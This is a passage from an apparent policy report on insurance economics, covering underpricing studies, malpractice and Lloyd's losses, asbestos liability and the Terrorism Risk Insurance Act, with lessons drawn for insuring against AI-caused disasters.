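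Buyers do seem to care somewhat about insurers' solvency, since Cummins and Danzon found that safer insurers could charge more between 1980 and 1988. But the weak solvency explanation only requires enough indifferent buyers for weak insurers to grow. Buyers who do care can also be misled by ratings. Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty, whose failures in the 1980s were very large for the time, kept the main rating agency's highest grade almost until regulators stepped in.

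All three failed insurers had expanded quickly into risky new kinds of liability cover and had let outside agents choose customers and set prices. They passed much of the risk to hundreds of reinsurers, some of which became insolvent or refused to pay. Guarantee funds expected to spend about $1.3 billion on the three failures. A congressional investigation blamed fraud and mismanagement. Harrington thought it exaggerated their role, because claims on policies from the early 1980s had grown unexpectedly across the industry and it is hard to tell afterwards whether an insurer underpriced on purpose. He suspected that some of the companies started to gamble only after they had suffered bad luck.

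### Harrington and Danzon's test

To tell these motives apart, Harrington and Danzon needed to know which insurers had charged too little. They had no data on prices for comparable policies, so they used two indirect signs of a low price.

One was the forecast revision. At the end of 1981, for example, each insurer reported how much it expected to pay for accidents that had happened that year. Five years later, after most of the claims had come in, it reported an updated figure. An insurer that had underestimated its claims would have to revise the figure upwards. So would an insurer that had knowingly cut prices, since it would probably have understated its expected claims to hide the low prices from regulators.

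The other sign was growth in premiums, since low prices attract customers. Either sign alone could mislead, because an insurer might have a large revision after courts unexpectedly changed the law, or grow quickly because it had a good sales force. A characteristic associated with low prices should be associated with both large revisions and fast growth.

The data covered about 240 insurance groups a year from 1980 to 1982. The main markers of weak solvency incentives were heavy use of reinsurance and the form of ownership. Regulators compared an insurer's size with its capital after subtracting the risks it had passed to reinsurers, so reinsurance could hide reckless growth. Mutuals should have less reason to gamble, because their policyholders own them and would be risking their own cover. The markers of poor information were recent entry into general liability and a small share of business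 in it. The regressions also controlled for each insurer's size and some differences in what it sold.

| Result | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast revision | +19% | +29% | +39% |
| Median forecast revision | +7% | +11% | +20% |
| Revision when money owed by reinsurers is 10 points more of assets | +16 points | +6 points* | +27 points |
| Premium growth when money owed by reinsurers is 10 points more of assets | +6 points | +10 points | +6 points |
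| Revision at mutuals, compared with other insurers | −14 points | −37 points | −26 points |
| Premium growth at mutuals, compared with other insurers | −8 points | −13 points | −3 points* |

The results marked with an asterisk could easily be chance. The others fit the weak solvency explanation. Insurers that relied heavily on reinsurance grew faster and had to revise their forecasts more, while mutuals grew more slowly and revised theirs less. Harrington and Danzon considered two other explanations, neither of which explains the differences in growth. Insurers with riskier customers might buy more reinsurance and also suffer larger surprises, and mutuals might sell safer kinds of cover.

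The markers of poor information explained the price cutting much less well. New entrants grew faster than other insurers in some years, but their forecasts were, if anything, revised less. Insurers that did little general liability business also grew faster in 1981 and 1982, but their revisions were not reliably larger. Harrington and Danzon concluded that their evidence was consistent with weak solvency incentives but not with differences in information among insurers.

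They then tested whether companies with larger revisions grew faster, holding other characteristics constant. An extra 10 points of revision was associated with about 3 points more growth in 1980, 5 in 1981 and 2 in 1982. These estimates depend heavily on a few unusual companies. Leaving out between two and four of them each year made the 1980 result statistically insignificant and the 1981 result borderline.

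Insurers across the industry also shared much of the error. More than half raised their forecasts in each year, and by 1982 the average revision was 39%. Reinsurers revised theirs by 43 to 60 points more than other companies with similar characteristics. If low prices had been the cause, reinsurers would also have grown faster, but they didn't. The most likely cause of the error is that liability claims became more expensive in ways that almost nobody foresaw, which affected reinsurers most because they covered the largest losses. Insurers can therefore lose a lot of money on a line of business even if they aren't using optimistic estimates to undercut one another.

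Harrington and Danzon's test is weaker evidence against the winner's curse than the conclusion suggests. It treats poor information as a matter of inexperience, and the data included only 16 to 25 recent entrants each year, with between 1.9% and 3.6% of the premiums. More importantly, the curse doesn't require inexperience. It also appeared among the identical insurers in the British working party's simulation. In such a market, no characteristic of a company would predict which insurer would err most, so the regressions would find nothing.

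The growth test also misses insurers that were merely optimistic by chance. It uses two-stage least squares, which keeps only the part of each insurer's revision that the company's recorded characteristics predict. The characteristics that identify the effect are reinsurance, debt and investments in shares, all markers of weak incentives to stay solvent. If an insurer's revision was large because of chance optimism, the method would discard it as noise.

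The test could also have missed some recklessness. Only insurers that survived for five years had a revision to measure, so the worst cases dropped out. Adding failed companies to the growth regressions made little difference, but Harrington and Danzon couldn't do the same for the revisions. The sample ends in 1982, before the two years with negative margins. If careful insurers matched their rivals' cuts, as the theory predicts, prices would have been low everywhere and comparisons between companies would understate the problem. The study is fairly good evidence that weak solvency incentives contributed to the soft market, but it doesn't estimate how much of the fall in prices those incentives caused.

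### Malpractice insurance in the 1990s

Malpractice insurance for doctors went through a similar sequence a decade later. After inflation, the median premium for three common kinds of doctor rose by 0% to 2% in 1996 and 1997, and by 17% to 18% in 2003. St. Paul, for decades the largest malpractice insurer, announced in December 2001 that it was leaving the malpractice market. Harrington, Danzon and Epstein (2008), in *"Crises" in Medical Malpractice Insurance*, looked for signs that insurers had cut prices too far between 1994 and 1999.

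Industry totals suggest that insurers charged too much in some years and too little in others. By corrected loss estimates, malpractice insurers lost 22% of premiums in 1983, made 43% in 1988 and lost 30% in 1999. For about a decade after the crisis of the 1980s, claims turned out lower than insurers had first estimated. Growth in reported losses explained 64% of the variation in premium growth from 1981 to 2003, and losses and interest rates together explained 76%. Most price changes therefore followed costs, which limits how much of the cycle could be due to price cutting.

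For individual companies, the researchers compared premium growth with the change in the loss ratio between an insurer's original report and its estimate in 2002:

change in loss ratio = a + b × premium growth + c × size + an adjustment for the year

If low prices bring in customers and then cause unexpected losses, b should be positive. Growth has many other causes, which push the estimate of b towards zero and make a positive result harder to find.

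Among insurers that were growing, b was 0.86 for the whole period. It was 0.35 from 1994 to 1996 and 1.19 from 1997 to 1999, when the market was softest. In that last period, an insurer that grew 10 points faster could expect its loss ratio to end up about 12 points worse relative to its first estimate. Harrington had found a similar pattern in 1990s general liability insurance, and it was also strongest among growing companies.

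Among all insurers together, b was only 0.15 and statistically insignificant, and among shrinking insurers there was no relationship. The researchers attribute this to some insurers shrinking because earlier underpricing had already got them into trouble. That is plausible, and they gave their reason for separating the groups when they described the method, but the main result depends on the separation.

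Only specialisation helped identify which insurers underpriced. Malpractice specialists grew more slowly, and their loss ratios worsened less, although the difference in loss ratios fell just short of statistical significance. Reinsurance and mutual ownership, the markers that had supported the weak solvency explanation in the 1980s, showed no consistent pattern. Ownership may have become a poor marker because many insurers that doctors had founded as mutuals had since changed their legal form.

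Specialists were mostly companies that doctors owned or sponsored. They probably understood malpractice risk better, and they had more reason to stay solvent because their owners depended on the coverage. The result therefore fits both the winner's curse and the weak solvency incentive. This study provides more direct evidence than the 1994 study that insurers underpriced and won business by doing so, but much weaker evidence of why.

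It also tested whether rapid growth gives warning of failure. Of ten malpractice insurers that became insolvent, three had grown significantly faster than comparable companies between 1994 and 1999, and five had grown significantly slower. St. Paul had also grown more slowly. The slow growers may have underpriced before 1994 and then cut back for the rest of the decade. A regulator who looked only for unusually rapid growth would have missed seven of the ten, though ten companies are too few to settle the question and the paper had no loss figures for them.

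### Independent Insurance

The British insurer Independent Insurance hid its losses from nearly everybody before it collapsed in June 2001. It had grown rapidly in the 1990s to become the country's third-largest property and casualty insurer, according to Insurance Journal. The newspaper The Independent reported that 500,000 individuals and organisations, including the London Fire Brigade, had to find new cover.

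Independent's figures had looked excellent only two years earlier. Parsons's *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* compares British insurers' loss ratios for 1999. For employers' liability, which covers injuries and illness among a company's workers, Independent reported 61%, while five large rivals reported between 88% and 116%. For general liability, it reported 36%, while the same rivals reported between 61% and 92%.

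The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2008) to the company's chief executive, Michael Bright, explains how the company did this. Staff entered reductions in the expected cost of claims on the computer system, but often kept increases on separate lists. They kept some large new claims on whiteboards. By April 2001, the lists held £35 million of increases and the whiteboards £42 million of new claims. The company estimated its unreported claims by extrapolating from the figures on the system, so each omission lowered that estimate as well. The outside actuaries, who certified the reserves every year, didn't know the lists existed.

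Independent also used reinsurance to hide its financial condition, as Harrington and Danzon suspected some American insurers of doing. In 2001 it announced contracts under which reinsurers would protect its reserves, but Bright had secretly signed other contracts under which the company would in effect pay the reinsurers back. Independent reported a profit of £22 million for 2000, when it had lost at least £180 million. A jury convicted Bright and two colleagues in 2007, and he was sentenced to seven years in prison. By then the statutory compensation scheme, Britain's version of a guarantee fund, had paid out more than £366 million, according to Insurance Age's *Serious Fraud Office Indie Trial statement*.

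How the losses began is less clear. The judge accepted that the fraud had started in a minor way and that Bright had settled on dishonesty by November 1998, so the company may have underestimated its claims honestly before it began to hide them. Parsons explains why a new insurer can easily make that mistake. When it starts selling employers' liability cover, accident claims arrive soon, but disease claims, which may eventually make up half the total, can take decades. Its early results will look better than those of established rivals, and it will be tempted to undercut them. In Parsons's survey, a number of British insurers complained that naive or rash newcomers made it very hard to keep prices adequate. Honest error could have led Independent into the kind of gamble that the weak solvency theory describes, in which case both explanations would apply to the company at different times.

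### Whether the cycle is real

Nobody disputes that insurance prices rise and fall. Economists do dispute whether they do so in a regular pattern. The usual test asks whether profitability in one year, q, depends on its level in the previous two:

q(t) = constant + φ₁ × q(t−1) + φ₂ × q(t−2) + random error

A cycle exists if φ₁² + 4φ₂ is negative, and its length in years is 2π ÷ arccos(φ₁ ÷ (2√(−φ₂))). For the United States from 1957 to 1979, Cummins and Outreville estimated φ₁ at 0.90 and φ₂ at −0.77, which implies a cycle of 6.1 years. They found cycles in 10 of the 13 countries they studied.

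Boyer and colleagues show that the test finds cycles too easily. If all values of φ₁ and φ₂ that keep the series stable were equally likely, two thirds of the possible pairs would imply a cycle. Of the 134 estimates they collected from earlier studies, 80 (60%) implied one, which is close to what random coefficients would produce. The estimated cycle length is also unreliable. With American data from 1967 to 2004, it is 8.6 years if the equation includes two earlier years and a time trend, and 10.9 years if it includes three earlier years and no trend. Those 38 years of data cover only three or four cycles of that length.

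They also tried to forecast profitability from 1981 onwards with eight methods for detecting cycles. None did significantly better than a simple forecast from past results. In simulations, the methods detected strong cycles in most cases, but they might have missed weak ones. The data also combine all lines of property and casualty insurance, which could hide a cycle in any one of them. In *Where Is The Insurance Cycle?*, the actuary Mildenhall (2018) similarly argues that the predictable cycle never existed. He says that prices and capacity did swing unpredictably, but that changes in the preceding decade had reduced these swings.

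The evidence of price cutting would be just as informative if soft markets arrived at random, because Harrington and his co-authors compared insurers with one another during a soft market. But if soft markets did arrive at random, a regulator or a careful insurer couldn't simply wait for the market to turn on schedule.

Catastrophe insurance prices swing widely, and the cause is usually easy to identify. Reinsurers raised their prices sharply after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and again after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and prices drifted down in the quieter years between and after. Catastrophe claims on property arrive quickly, and Gron's evidence for the capital theory comes from lines with similarly fast claims. Because prices depend on when disasters happen, there is no reason to expect them to rise and fall at regular intervals. Cyber insurance, a newer line, has also had a recent hard market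 followed by falling prices.

In American general liability insurance, claims took several years to show that prices had been too low. A layer that pays only after an AI disaster could go without a claim for decades, so a soft market there could last much longer. It might end for an unrelated reason, such as a hurricane that used up the same insurers' capital. Until a disaster happened, there would also be no revisions to loss estimates from which to identify the insurers that had underpriced.

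## Asbestos

Insurers who covered asbestos companies took decades to find out that they had charged too little, whereas American liability insurers who made the same mistake in the early 1980s mostly found out within about five years. Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre that shipyards, builders and factories used widely until the early 1970s. People who inhale it can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that may appear 20 to 50 years later. Their lawsuits led to claims on ordinary liability policies, whose premiums included next to nothing for asbestos. American insurers have since paid or set aside about $97 billion for these claims.

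### How ordinary policies came to cover asbestos

A general liability policy covered the damages that a company owed for injuries during the policy year, without listing the products that might cause them. Insurers usually set the premium by multiplying the company's sales or payroll by a rate based on past claims for its type of business. While hardly anybody sued over asbestos, the rate included almost nothing for it, so insurers provided silent coverage on a huge scale. In 1966 American insurers rewrote the standard policy to cover "occurrences", which explicitly included gradual exposure to harmful conditions as well as sudden accidents.

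The policy limit usually applied to each occurrence, and what counted as an occurrence was open to argument. If a manufacturer's decision to sell insulation without a warning was one occurrence, an insurer with a $1 million limit owed at most $1 million. If each worker's exposure was a separate occurrence, the insurer could owe up to $1 million per worker. Many policies also capped the year's total for injuries from products, but often not for injuries from the customer's own operations, such as installing insulation.

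For a long time the chance of a successful lawsuit was small. Workers' compensation laws stopped most sick workers from suing their employers, and workers who sued a manufacturer generally had to prove negligence. In 1963 California's highest court held a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence, a rule known as strict product liability. Two years later the American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of the law that judges often follow, recommended much the same rule for the whole country. A federal appeals court applied it to asbestos in 1973, in the case of an insulation worker named Clarence Borel, and held that manufacturers had to warn users about dangers that an expert in the field would have known of.

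New Jersey's highest court went further in 1982, when it refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have known of the danger at the time of sale. Insurers had to pay under these new rules even on policies they had sold decades before, because those policies covered whatever the law made the customer owe.

Courts also had to decide which years' insurers should pay. As the law firm Carlton Fields points out, a disease that develops over decades has no clear date of injury, unlike a dog bite or a car accident. In *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the injury happened during the years of exposure and divided the cost among those years.

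A year later, the D.C. Circuit gave a much broader answer in *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981). Keene made asbestos products from 1948 to 1972 and held policies from several insurers between 1961 and 1980, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Keene Corp. v. Insurance Co. of North America* (1982). The court held that inhaling the fibres, having them in the lungs and falling ill each triggered coverage. It defined bodily injury as "any part of the single injurious process" (quoted in Coverage Opinions' *Happy 40th B-day To Keene*).

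Suppose a worker handled a manufacturer's asbestos insulation from 1965 to 1970 and fell ill in 1979. If coverage depended only on when the worker fell ill, the 1979 insurer would pay, and if it depended only on exposure, the insurers from 1965 to 1970 would share the cost. Under the Keene rule, the manufacturer can demand full payment under any one of its 15 annual policies from 1965 to 1979, including the policy for 1974, when the worker neither handled asbestos nor felt ill. The insurer it picks can then ask the others to contribute. Only one policy's limit applies to each worker, but a manufacturer with thousands of claims could draw on nearly every policy it had bought.

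Other courts reached different answers. In *Abex Corporation v. Maryland Casualty Company*, a dispute under New York law, the D.C. Circuit had to consider whether the Keene rule applied at all. How much an insurer owed on a policy from the 1960s could therefore depend on which state's law governed it, which neither side had any reason to think about when they signed.

### How the cost grew

In *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a RAND study, Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) count about 730,000 people who had filed asbestos claims in the United States by the end of 2002. Companies and insurers had spent more than $70 billion by then. Claimants kept 42 cents of each dollar, 27 cents went to their lawyers and related costs, and 31 cents went to defence costs. Defence therefore added about 45% to what claimants and their lawyers received. Standard policies required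 the insurer to pay for the customer's defence, usually on top of the policy limit.

The first lawsuits, in the 1970s, named about 300 companies that processed asbestos or used it heavily, according to EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*. By 2002, Carroll and colleagues report, claimants had named at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, and 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification included at least one defendant. Many claimants had worked in places such as textile or food factories, where asbestos was present but workers didn't routinely handle it. At least 73 companies with many claims against them had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, which gave claimants more reason to pursue the rest. About 90% of new claims came from people without cancer, so an insurer that had forecast the number of cancers perfectly would still have badly underestimated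 the number of claims. Most claimants without cancer seem to have had no injury that affected their daily lives.

Forecasters kept underestimating the cost even after the main legal rulings. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) wrote that most people had expected the litigation to decline by the end of the twentieth century, but it was accelerating. It cited two estimates of the eventual cost, $200 billion and $275 billion. Milliman's *Asbestos A moving target* also gives the higher figure, and assigns about $175 billion to defendants, $70 billion to American insurers and $30 billion to foreign ones.

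The rating agency AM Best has estimated the eventual cost of asbestos claims to American insurers, after reinsurance, since before 2009. Claims Journal (2009) and *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (Claims Journal, 2012) describe the first two increases in the estimate. The agency announced the third in a 2016 report and gave its latest figures in *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*.

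| Date of report | Estimated eventual cost | What insurers had recorded |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | $75 billion, up from $65 billion | More than $66 billion in total by the end of 2008 |
| December 2012 | $85 billion | About $2 billion of new losses a year |
| November 2016 | $100 billion | About $2.1 billion of new losses a year |
| December 2025 | $100 billion, unchanged | $1.5 billion of new losses in 2024 |

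By the end of 2008, insurers had already recorded more losses than AM Best had expected in total. *Asbestos and Pollution* (Altonji, 2010), which presents the agency's reasoning, attributes the 2009 increase in its estimate partly to a rising share of mesothelioma claims and a "subtle shift away from products". Claims about a company's operations were attractive to claimants because the annual cap on product claims didn't apply.

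The 2025 estimate may also prove too low. New losses in 2024 were 37% higher than the year before, and insurers had only about $3 billion left to set aside before reaching the estimated $100 billion. Two more years like 2024 would use that up. About a dozen large insurers drove the rise, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* (2025). One of them, Travelers, reviews its asbestos reserves every year and added $220 million in 2019 (Claims Journal, *Travelers Profit Misses on Higher Reserves for Claims*, 2019) and $277 million in 2025 (*Travelers beats estimates but shares fall 3% on higher asbestos charges*). Most of the policies concerned are more than 40 years old.

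### Lloyd's of London

Lloyd's is a market in which members back groups called syndicates, and professional underwriters sell insurance on the syndicates' behalf. Until 1994 the members were all individuals, known as Names, who pledged everything they owned. By the late 1980s there were more than 30,000 Names. For decades, syndicates had sold liability cover to American companies and reinsurance to American insurers.

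Lloyd's owners, called Names, had unlimited liability, so their incentive to stay solvent should have been strong. But the Names didn't choose the risks or set the prices. Underwriters and agents did, and they earned fees and a share of the profits. In a disaster, they lost only what they had staked as Names themselves.

Each syndicate legally lasted for one year. After three years its members usually closed the accounts by paying the members of a later year, typically in the same syndicate, to take over the remaining claims. Because each year's members passed old policies on to the next, someone who joined in 1980 could become responsible for policies from the 1940s. The payment was in effect an insurance premium, and for asbestos it was often far too low, so the incoming members had to cover the difference.

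When a Lloyd's syndicate closed its accounts, it paid another syndicate to take over its remaining liabilities. Competition had little to do with the price, since the same underwriter usually acted for both sides. Early in 1982, one of the market's audit firms warned Lloyd's that it couldn't reliably estimate future asbestos claims, but syndicates kept closing their accounts. Later, some could find nobody to take over their liabilities, and the Names, the individuals who backed those syndicates, could not leave.

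Names also lost heavily on reinsurance against natural and industrial disasters. Syndicates sold each other cover for losses above a certain size, then bought similar cover for the risks they had taken on, often from the same small group. Suppose syndicates A, B and C each bear the first £10 million of a loss and buy £60 million of cover above that, A from B, B from C and C from A. A disaster costs A £40 million. A claims £30 million from B, B claims £20 million from C, and C claims £10 million from A. A has already borne its first £10 million, so it passes the new claim to B, and the claim keeps circulating until A's cover runs out. A ends up losing £20 million, and B and C lose £10 million each. Together they have made £150 million of claims on one another over a £40 million disaster.

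Underwriters charged little for the highest layers of this cover because they assumed only a gigantic disaster could reach them. But in the example, a £40 million loss exhausts a £60 million layer. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and the European storms of early 1990 set off chains of this kind. The losses were concentrated in the syndicates that had sold the most of this reinsurance. In 1994 a London judge found that the Gooda Walker agency, which ran several of them, had negligently taken on exposure without properly working out its size. This looks much more like the winner's curse than asbestos does, since the syndicates least worried about the risk ended up with the most of it.

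From 1988 to 1992 Lloyd's lost about £8 billion, partly from disasters and partly from American liability claims. Short of money and under pressure from the government, it admitted companies as members in 1994, as Insurance Journal recounts. In September 1996 it moved nearly all its non-life liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer called Equitas. FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (1998) gives the aims as ending the lawsuits across the market and separating the old losses from future business. New members could then join without inheriting those losses. The Names, Lloyd's individual members, had to pay Equitas substantial premiums, and the courts rejected every challenge to this, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *The status of Lloyd's*.

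More than 200 Names accused Lloyd's of fraud, arguing that its management had encouraged them to join without disclosing the scale of the asbestos claims. Lloyd's replied that the danger was well known but that nobody had discovered the extent of the problem at first (Insurance Journal, 2000). In 2002 the Court of Appeal cleared Lloyd's of fraud but found that its brochures had wrongly told Names that the market had an auditing system that produced reasonable estimates of outstanding liabilities.

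### What kind of failure it was

If the winner's curse caused the asbestos losses, the insurers that quoted asbestos companies the lowest prices should have lost the most. Nobody seems to have collected the quotes that would test this. *Equitas Re Shortchanging of Corporate America Made Easy Part I* comes closest, saying that American companies usually bought this cover cheaply in London. But it is a polemic on behalf of policyholders, and cover that was cheap compared with the eventual claims may not have been cheaper than what rival insurers offered.

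Asbestos losses are concentrated, but this may not be evidence of the winner's curse. Risk & Insurance reports that the five largest holders have 44% of the industry's reserves for asbestos and environmental claims. The largest, Berkshire Hathaway, takes over other insurers' old liabilities for a fee, including those of Equitas from 2007. The simplest explanation for the other four is that they insured many industrial companies for a long time.

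The mechanism also fits asbestos badly. For most of the period, liability insurers had no separate estimates of asbestos disease to disagree about, and every quote left the disease out. The Keene rule further weakened the link between price and loss, because an insurer that had charged twice as much as its rivals for one year of cover could still owe the full amount of the same worker's claim.

AM Best's forecasts are better evidence that everybody made the same error. The agency doesn't sell insurance, so it had no customers to win by estimating low, but it still had to raise its estimate of asbestos losses by more than half between 2009 and 2016. It relies partly on insurers' reports, so its errors aren't independent of theirs. Even so, insurers could underestimate those losses without competitive pressure.

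Some insurers and doctors knew about the disease. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported to the US government that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned asbestos workers away because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Anthony Lanza, a doctor at Metropolitan Life, published a study of lung damage among asbestos workers in 1935. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues reported on 632 insulation workers in the New York area. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when about seven such deaths would have been normal.

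But a liability underwriter needed to know both how many workers would get sick and whether the manufacturer would have to pay them. Suppose an underwriter in 1960 had known that a manufacturer's insulation would kill 100 workers, and that each could recover $100,000 if he won in court. If one in a hundred could win under the law of the time, the expected loss was $100,000. If nearly all could win under later law, it was about $10 million. An underwriter who relied on the law of the time would have underestimated the loss by a factor of about 100, even though he knew how many workers would die. To estimate it correctly, he would also have had to foresee strict liability, the Keene rule and mass settlements with people who weren't seriously ill.

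Most policies from the 1940s and 1950s probably weren't underpriced, given what insurers could have known at the time. Insurers had less excuse for underpricing after Selikoff's study, and much less after Borel won his case in 1973. They did eventually respond, for example by excluding asbestos claims. Two insurers included this exclusion in policies worth $52 million that they sold in 1981 and 1982 to Asten, which made asbestos felts for the paper industry, as the federal judge Stapleton recorded in a later dispute over the exclusion.

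Competition may help explain why insurers were slow to exclude asbestos or charge enough for it. In the late 1970s, an insurer that did either risked losing the customer to one that didn't. That would be closer to the undercutting that Harrington and Danzon describe than to a failure to notice the risk. Without insurers' price quotes from those years, this remains a plausible guess, and it can't explain the decades before.

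A higher premium would also have been a poor remedy for changes in the law, because an insurer has no good way to calculate an ambiguity load for a legal rule that doesn't exist yet. It can more easily limit what a change could cost, for example by capping the total it pays in a year across all types of claims, or by selling claims-made policies, which cover only claims that customers report while the policy is in force. American insurers introduced a claims-made version of the standard general liability policy in the 1980s, partly because of asbestos.

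### What could happen again with AI

The conditions that made asbestos policies so expensive for insurers exist for AI to varying degrees. Many liability policies still neither name nor exclude AI. The law is also unsettled. The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, while American courts have not yet decided when strict liability applies to software. A ruling on this question in 2030 could change what insurers owe on policies they are selling now.

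Claims could also spread far beyond the companies insurers consider risky. Asbestos lawsuits began with about 300 companies and reached nearly every industry, because nearly all of them had used the material. Businesses of all kinds now use AI, so an insurer that watched only AI developers could miss most of its exposure. If a developer went bankrupt after a disaster, victims would have a strong reason to sue the companies that had used its models.

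Some AI harms could build up slowly enough to raise the problem in Keene. Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses slightly too many tumours for six years before anyone notices. Patients could argue that each year of missed treatment was part of one continuing injury, and the hospital could claim under every policy it held in those years. Claims-made policies would avoid much of this, but general liability insurers still commonly sell cover by occurrence.

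Unlike asbestos injuries, a sudden disaster such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would have a known date, so insurers would usually have to pay on only one year's policies. They could add exclusions at the next renewal, before they had sold another three decades of cover. Lawyers might still argue that the injury began when the developer released the model, but that would probably add a few years of policies rather than 30.

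However, the long delay also gave insurers time to pay for asbestos. American insurers have spread the cost over about half a century, and they paid $1.8 billion in 2024. Those that survived could pay old claims from new profits. Losses of about £8 billion over five years nearly ruined Lloyd's. If a sudden AI disaster cost insurers $100 billion, they would have a few years at most to find the money.

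## Terrorism and pandemic losses

Trout estimates that the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, out of roughly $80 billion in total damage. This was the industry's largest loss from a single event up to that time, and insurers had to pay most of it within a few years, rather than over half a century as with asbestos. Insurers had charged nothing for terrorism coverage in most of the policies that paid out.

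### Terrorism cover before and after the attacks

Before 2001, standard American commercial policies covered terrorism, either explicitly or because nothing excluded it (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Insurers usually charged nothing extra for this cover, even after a truck bomb under the World Trade Center cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in 1993. Bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993 also did enormous damage, and when reinsurers withdrew, the British government agreed to back a terrorism insurance pool. Trout finds it curious that American insurers hardly reacted to attacks of this size.

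Free terrorism cover made some sense if the worst possible attack was about as bad as the worst so far. A $500 million attack every five years would cost an average of $100 million a year, less than 0.1% of the more than $100 billion that American businesses paid for insurance each year. Insurers mistakenly treated the largest past loss as a guide to the largest possible one.

Some large buyers did pay separately for terrorism cover. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of it, which would cover the claims only if a total loss happened less than once in 6,000 years. After the attacks, the airport could get just $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. Trout reports that its premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The new price was 4.6% of the limit, close to the 5% that a reinsurance broker might add for the cost of capital alone. Much of the increase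 may therefore have been a correction, since the old price had allowed almost nothing for capital.

Reinsurers paid about two thirds of the September 11 claims, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). After the attacks, they began to exclude terrorism. Insurers asked state regulators for permission to do the same, and most regulators had agreed by early 2002. With their capital depleted, insurers also raised prices and cut cover for risks unrelated to terrorism, as the capital-shock theory of the underwriting cycle predicts.

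Lenders often won't finance a building that its owner can't insure. Trout and colleagues say that the collapse of terrorism cover froze construction and grounded aviation. They warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports only that some observers feared a wide economic impact. Congress passed the act in 2002, so it is unknown how long the market would have taken to recover by itself.

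### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act works

The Act created a government backstop, a promise to pay part of the losses that private insurers would otherwise bear. It applies to most commercial property and liability insurance, but not to professional liability, homeowners, health or life insurance. Every insurer that sells the eligible kinds must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms and limits as its cover for other events. The insurer can set the price, subject to state law, and the customer can decline the cover.

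After an attack, insurers first pay their customers' claims. They can ask the government for money only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in total that year. To be certified, an attack must have caused at least $5 million of insured losses, and its perpetrators must have been trying to coerce the public or influence the government.

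Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from eligible insurance in the previous year. Above that, the government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. An insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums and $3 billion of claims would pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.4 billion altogether. If total losses for the year exceed $100 billion, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay for the excess.

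Insurers pay no premium for this protection. If the government pays, the Treasury recovers some or all of the money through a surcharge on eligible policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. If insurers pay less than the industry retention ($58.7 billion for 2026) or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller, the Treasury must collect 140% of the difference. It may choose to recover more.

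| | $40 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deductibles of the insurers affected (assumed) | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Insurers' 20% share of the rest | $6 billion | $14 billion |
| Government's 80% share of the rest | $24 billion | $56 billion |
| Surcharge the Treasury must collect afterwards | $33.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The government would gain money after the smaller attack, while the larger one could cost taxpayers about $35 billion. An insurer with a dangerous concentration of policies in one city gets the same free protection as one that covers scattered rural shops, and nearly every business in the country would help pay the surcharge. This resembles the guarantee funds, which let careless insurers pass their losses to careful ones. The deductible limits the effect, because a large insurer could lose billions of dollars before the government paid anything.

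The Act would help with only some AI disasters. A terrorist attack carried out with AI could qualify, but an accident at an AI developer couldn't, because nobody would have intended to coerce anyone. Even a deliberate release of an engineered virus might produce few eligible claims. Insurers only have to offer terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover, so a general exclusion for biological harm can apply to terrorism too. Workers' compensation is the main exception, since state law requires it to cover terrorism without a limit.

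### Terrorism prices since 2002

The Treasury has never certified an attack, and the government has never paid a claim under the Act. Terrorism cover became widely available soon after 2002, and its price has stayed low and steady. The Treasury estimates that insurers, excluding captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover), earned $64.1 billion in premiums for it between 2003 and 2025, or 1% to 2% of premiums for the eligible kinds of insurance. The Congressional Research Service gives a total of $73.2 billion, which apparently includes captives.

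It is hard to say whether these prices are adequate. The lower total comes to about $2.8 billion a year. September 11 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, so the premiums would pay for an attack of that size roughly once every 21 years if insurers had no expenses and bore the whole loss. Even if such attacks came once every 21 years on average, there would be about a one-in-three chance of none in the 23 years from 2003 to 2025. Since the government would pay much of a large loss, a premium could also cover the insurer's expected share and still be far below the full expected cost of an attack.

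Insurers now buy computer models of terrorism risk, and Trout cites evidence that they charge some sectors more than others. Underwriters have told researchers that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing. Still, 30% to 35% of terrorism cover comes as part of a broader policy with no specific charge. For a small shop far from any likely target, the right charge may be too small to list separately.

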